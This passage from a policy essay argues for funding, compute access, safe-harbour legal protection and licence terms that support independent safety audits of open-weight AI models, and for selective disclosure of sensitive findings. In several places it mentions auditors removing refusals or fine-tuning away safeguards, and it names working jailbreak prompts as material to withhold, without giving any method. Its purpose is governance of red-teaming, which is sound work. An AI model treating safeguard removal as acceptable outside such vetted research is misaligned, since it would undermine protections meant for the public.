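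Private donations can help too, but they need the same scrutiny as fees. AVERI, the non-profit whose head led the work on assurance levels, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Some of it came from employees of leading AI companies. Such donors may sincerely want more oversight, and disclosing their gifts lets readers judge whether the money could influence the work.

#### Shared computing

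Free access to a model's weights is of little use to an auditor who can't afford to run the model. A public computing centre could let accredited auditors run large open models and carry out tampering evaluations, but the terms of access matter as much as the hardware. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources they needed had at most partial independence.

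They also examined joint tests by government AI institutes, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. Despite their contribution, the Kenyan researchers may have been unable to repeat the evaluation on their own.

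A shared centre should promise auditors a fixed amount of computing time that nobody can withdraw because of an unwelcome finding. Auditors should be free to choose which models to test, and should need the centre's permission only to publish dangerous details. Credits from an AI company or cloud provider are still useful, but an auditor who depends on renewing them has a reason not to offend the donor.

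#### A charge on large hosting services

Companies can earn money by running open models for customers without having paid to develop the models or test their safety. A small charge on this revenue could fund audits of the models that matter most. To illustrate with invented figures, if these companies earned $5 billion a year from running open models, a 0.2% charge would raise $10 million, enough for 25 audits at $400,000 each.

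The charge should apply to paid computing, not to free downloads. A fee on every download would mostly hurt sites that distribute small research models, and people could avoid it by sharing files directly. A charge on paid computing would still miss companies that run open models on their own servers. The large ones could pay a licence fee or a general levy on AI use, although either would be harder to collect.

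Hosting companies should not choose the auditors either, because they could lose customers over a bad result. Tech Policy Press published a plan for an industry fund under an independent non-profit, which would also reduce the antitrust concerns raised when competitors pool their money. The fund could decide which derivatives to test using triggers like those described earlier, such as specialist training in biology or a serious incident. It would act as the auditors' client when a model has no responsible developer.

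### Legal protection for researchers

Uninvited outside auditors face other risks. Researchers who test a closed model through an online service may break its terms by trying to get past the safeguards, and the company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. Adan and colleagues note that such threats have led to calls for a "safe harbour", a guarantee that protects researchers who act in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports similar calls from experts, who compare AI testing with research on software security.

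Brundage and colleagues would give researchers this protection only if they follow established practice, so that people harmed by careless research still have a remedy. For example, a safe harbour could protect a researcher who removes a model's refusals on a secure computer and reports the results. It should not protect one who uploads the unrestricted version for anyone to use, or lets an agent attack a real company.

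Open weights remove part of the problem, because a company cannot cut off access to a copy on a researcher's own computer. Licences can still obstruct audits. A rule against using a model for anything related to weapons or hacking may, if read literally, forbid testing whether the model can help with them. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not grant people or companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, so an auditor there could obtain the files without having clear permission to test them.

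Licences could also forbid people to publish test results, as some database companies' licences have done for decades. Developers can avoid these problems with a short clause that lets people do good-faith safety research, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and publish the findings. Regulators could require this clause in the licences of powerful models. It would do little harm to an honest developer, since people who want to misuse the model will ignore the licence.

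In many countries it is illegal to create sexual images of children for any purpose, so researchers there cannot test an open image model by asking it to produce them, even with the developer's permission. Only lawmakers can authorise vetted organisations to run such tests, and they should set strict conditions for storing and destroying the results.

### When should auditors withhold a finding?

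Auditors normally build trust by showing their work, but some of the evidence could help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours as much transparency as possible. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the exception as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive material such as weapons questions and details of how to defeat safeguards. It also reports, from another discussion among evaluators, that exactly what they should share remains an open question.

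Whether to publish a detail should depend on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities. A score, a general description of the attack and its approximate cost usually help the public more than they help criminals. A working prompt, a dataset for restoring dangerous knowledge or the weights of a modified model can save an attacker much of the work. If the method is already widely known, hiding it achieves little and makes the result harder to check.

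Auditors can give the developer and regulator every detail of their findings before an open model is released. After release, some details may have to stay private for as long as people use the model, because no fix will reach every copy.

The developer should not have the final say on what is too dangerous to publish, because it could hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. An oversight body or a second auditor with suitable expertise could read the restricted evidence and check whether it supports the public conclusion. The public report should disclose what kind of material was withheld, who decided to withhold it, who has checked it, and any disagreement between the developer and the auditors about redactions.
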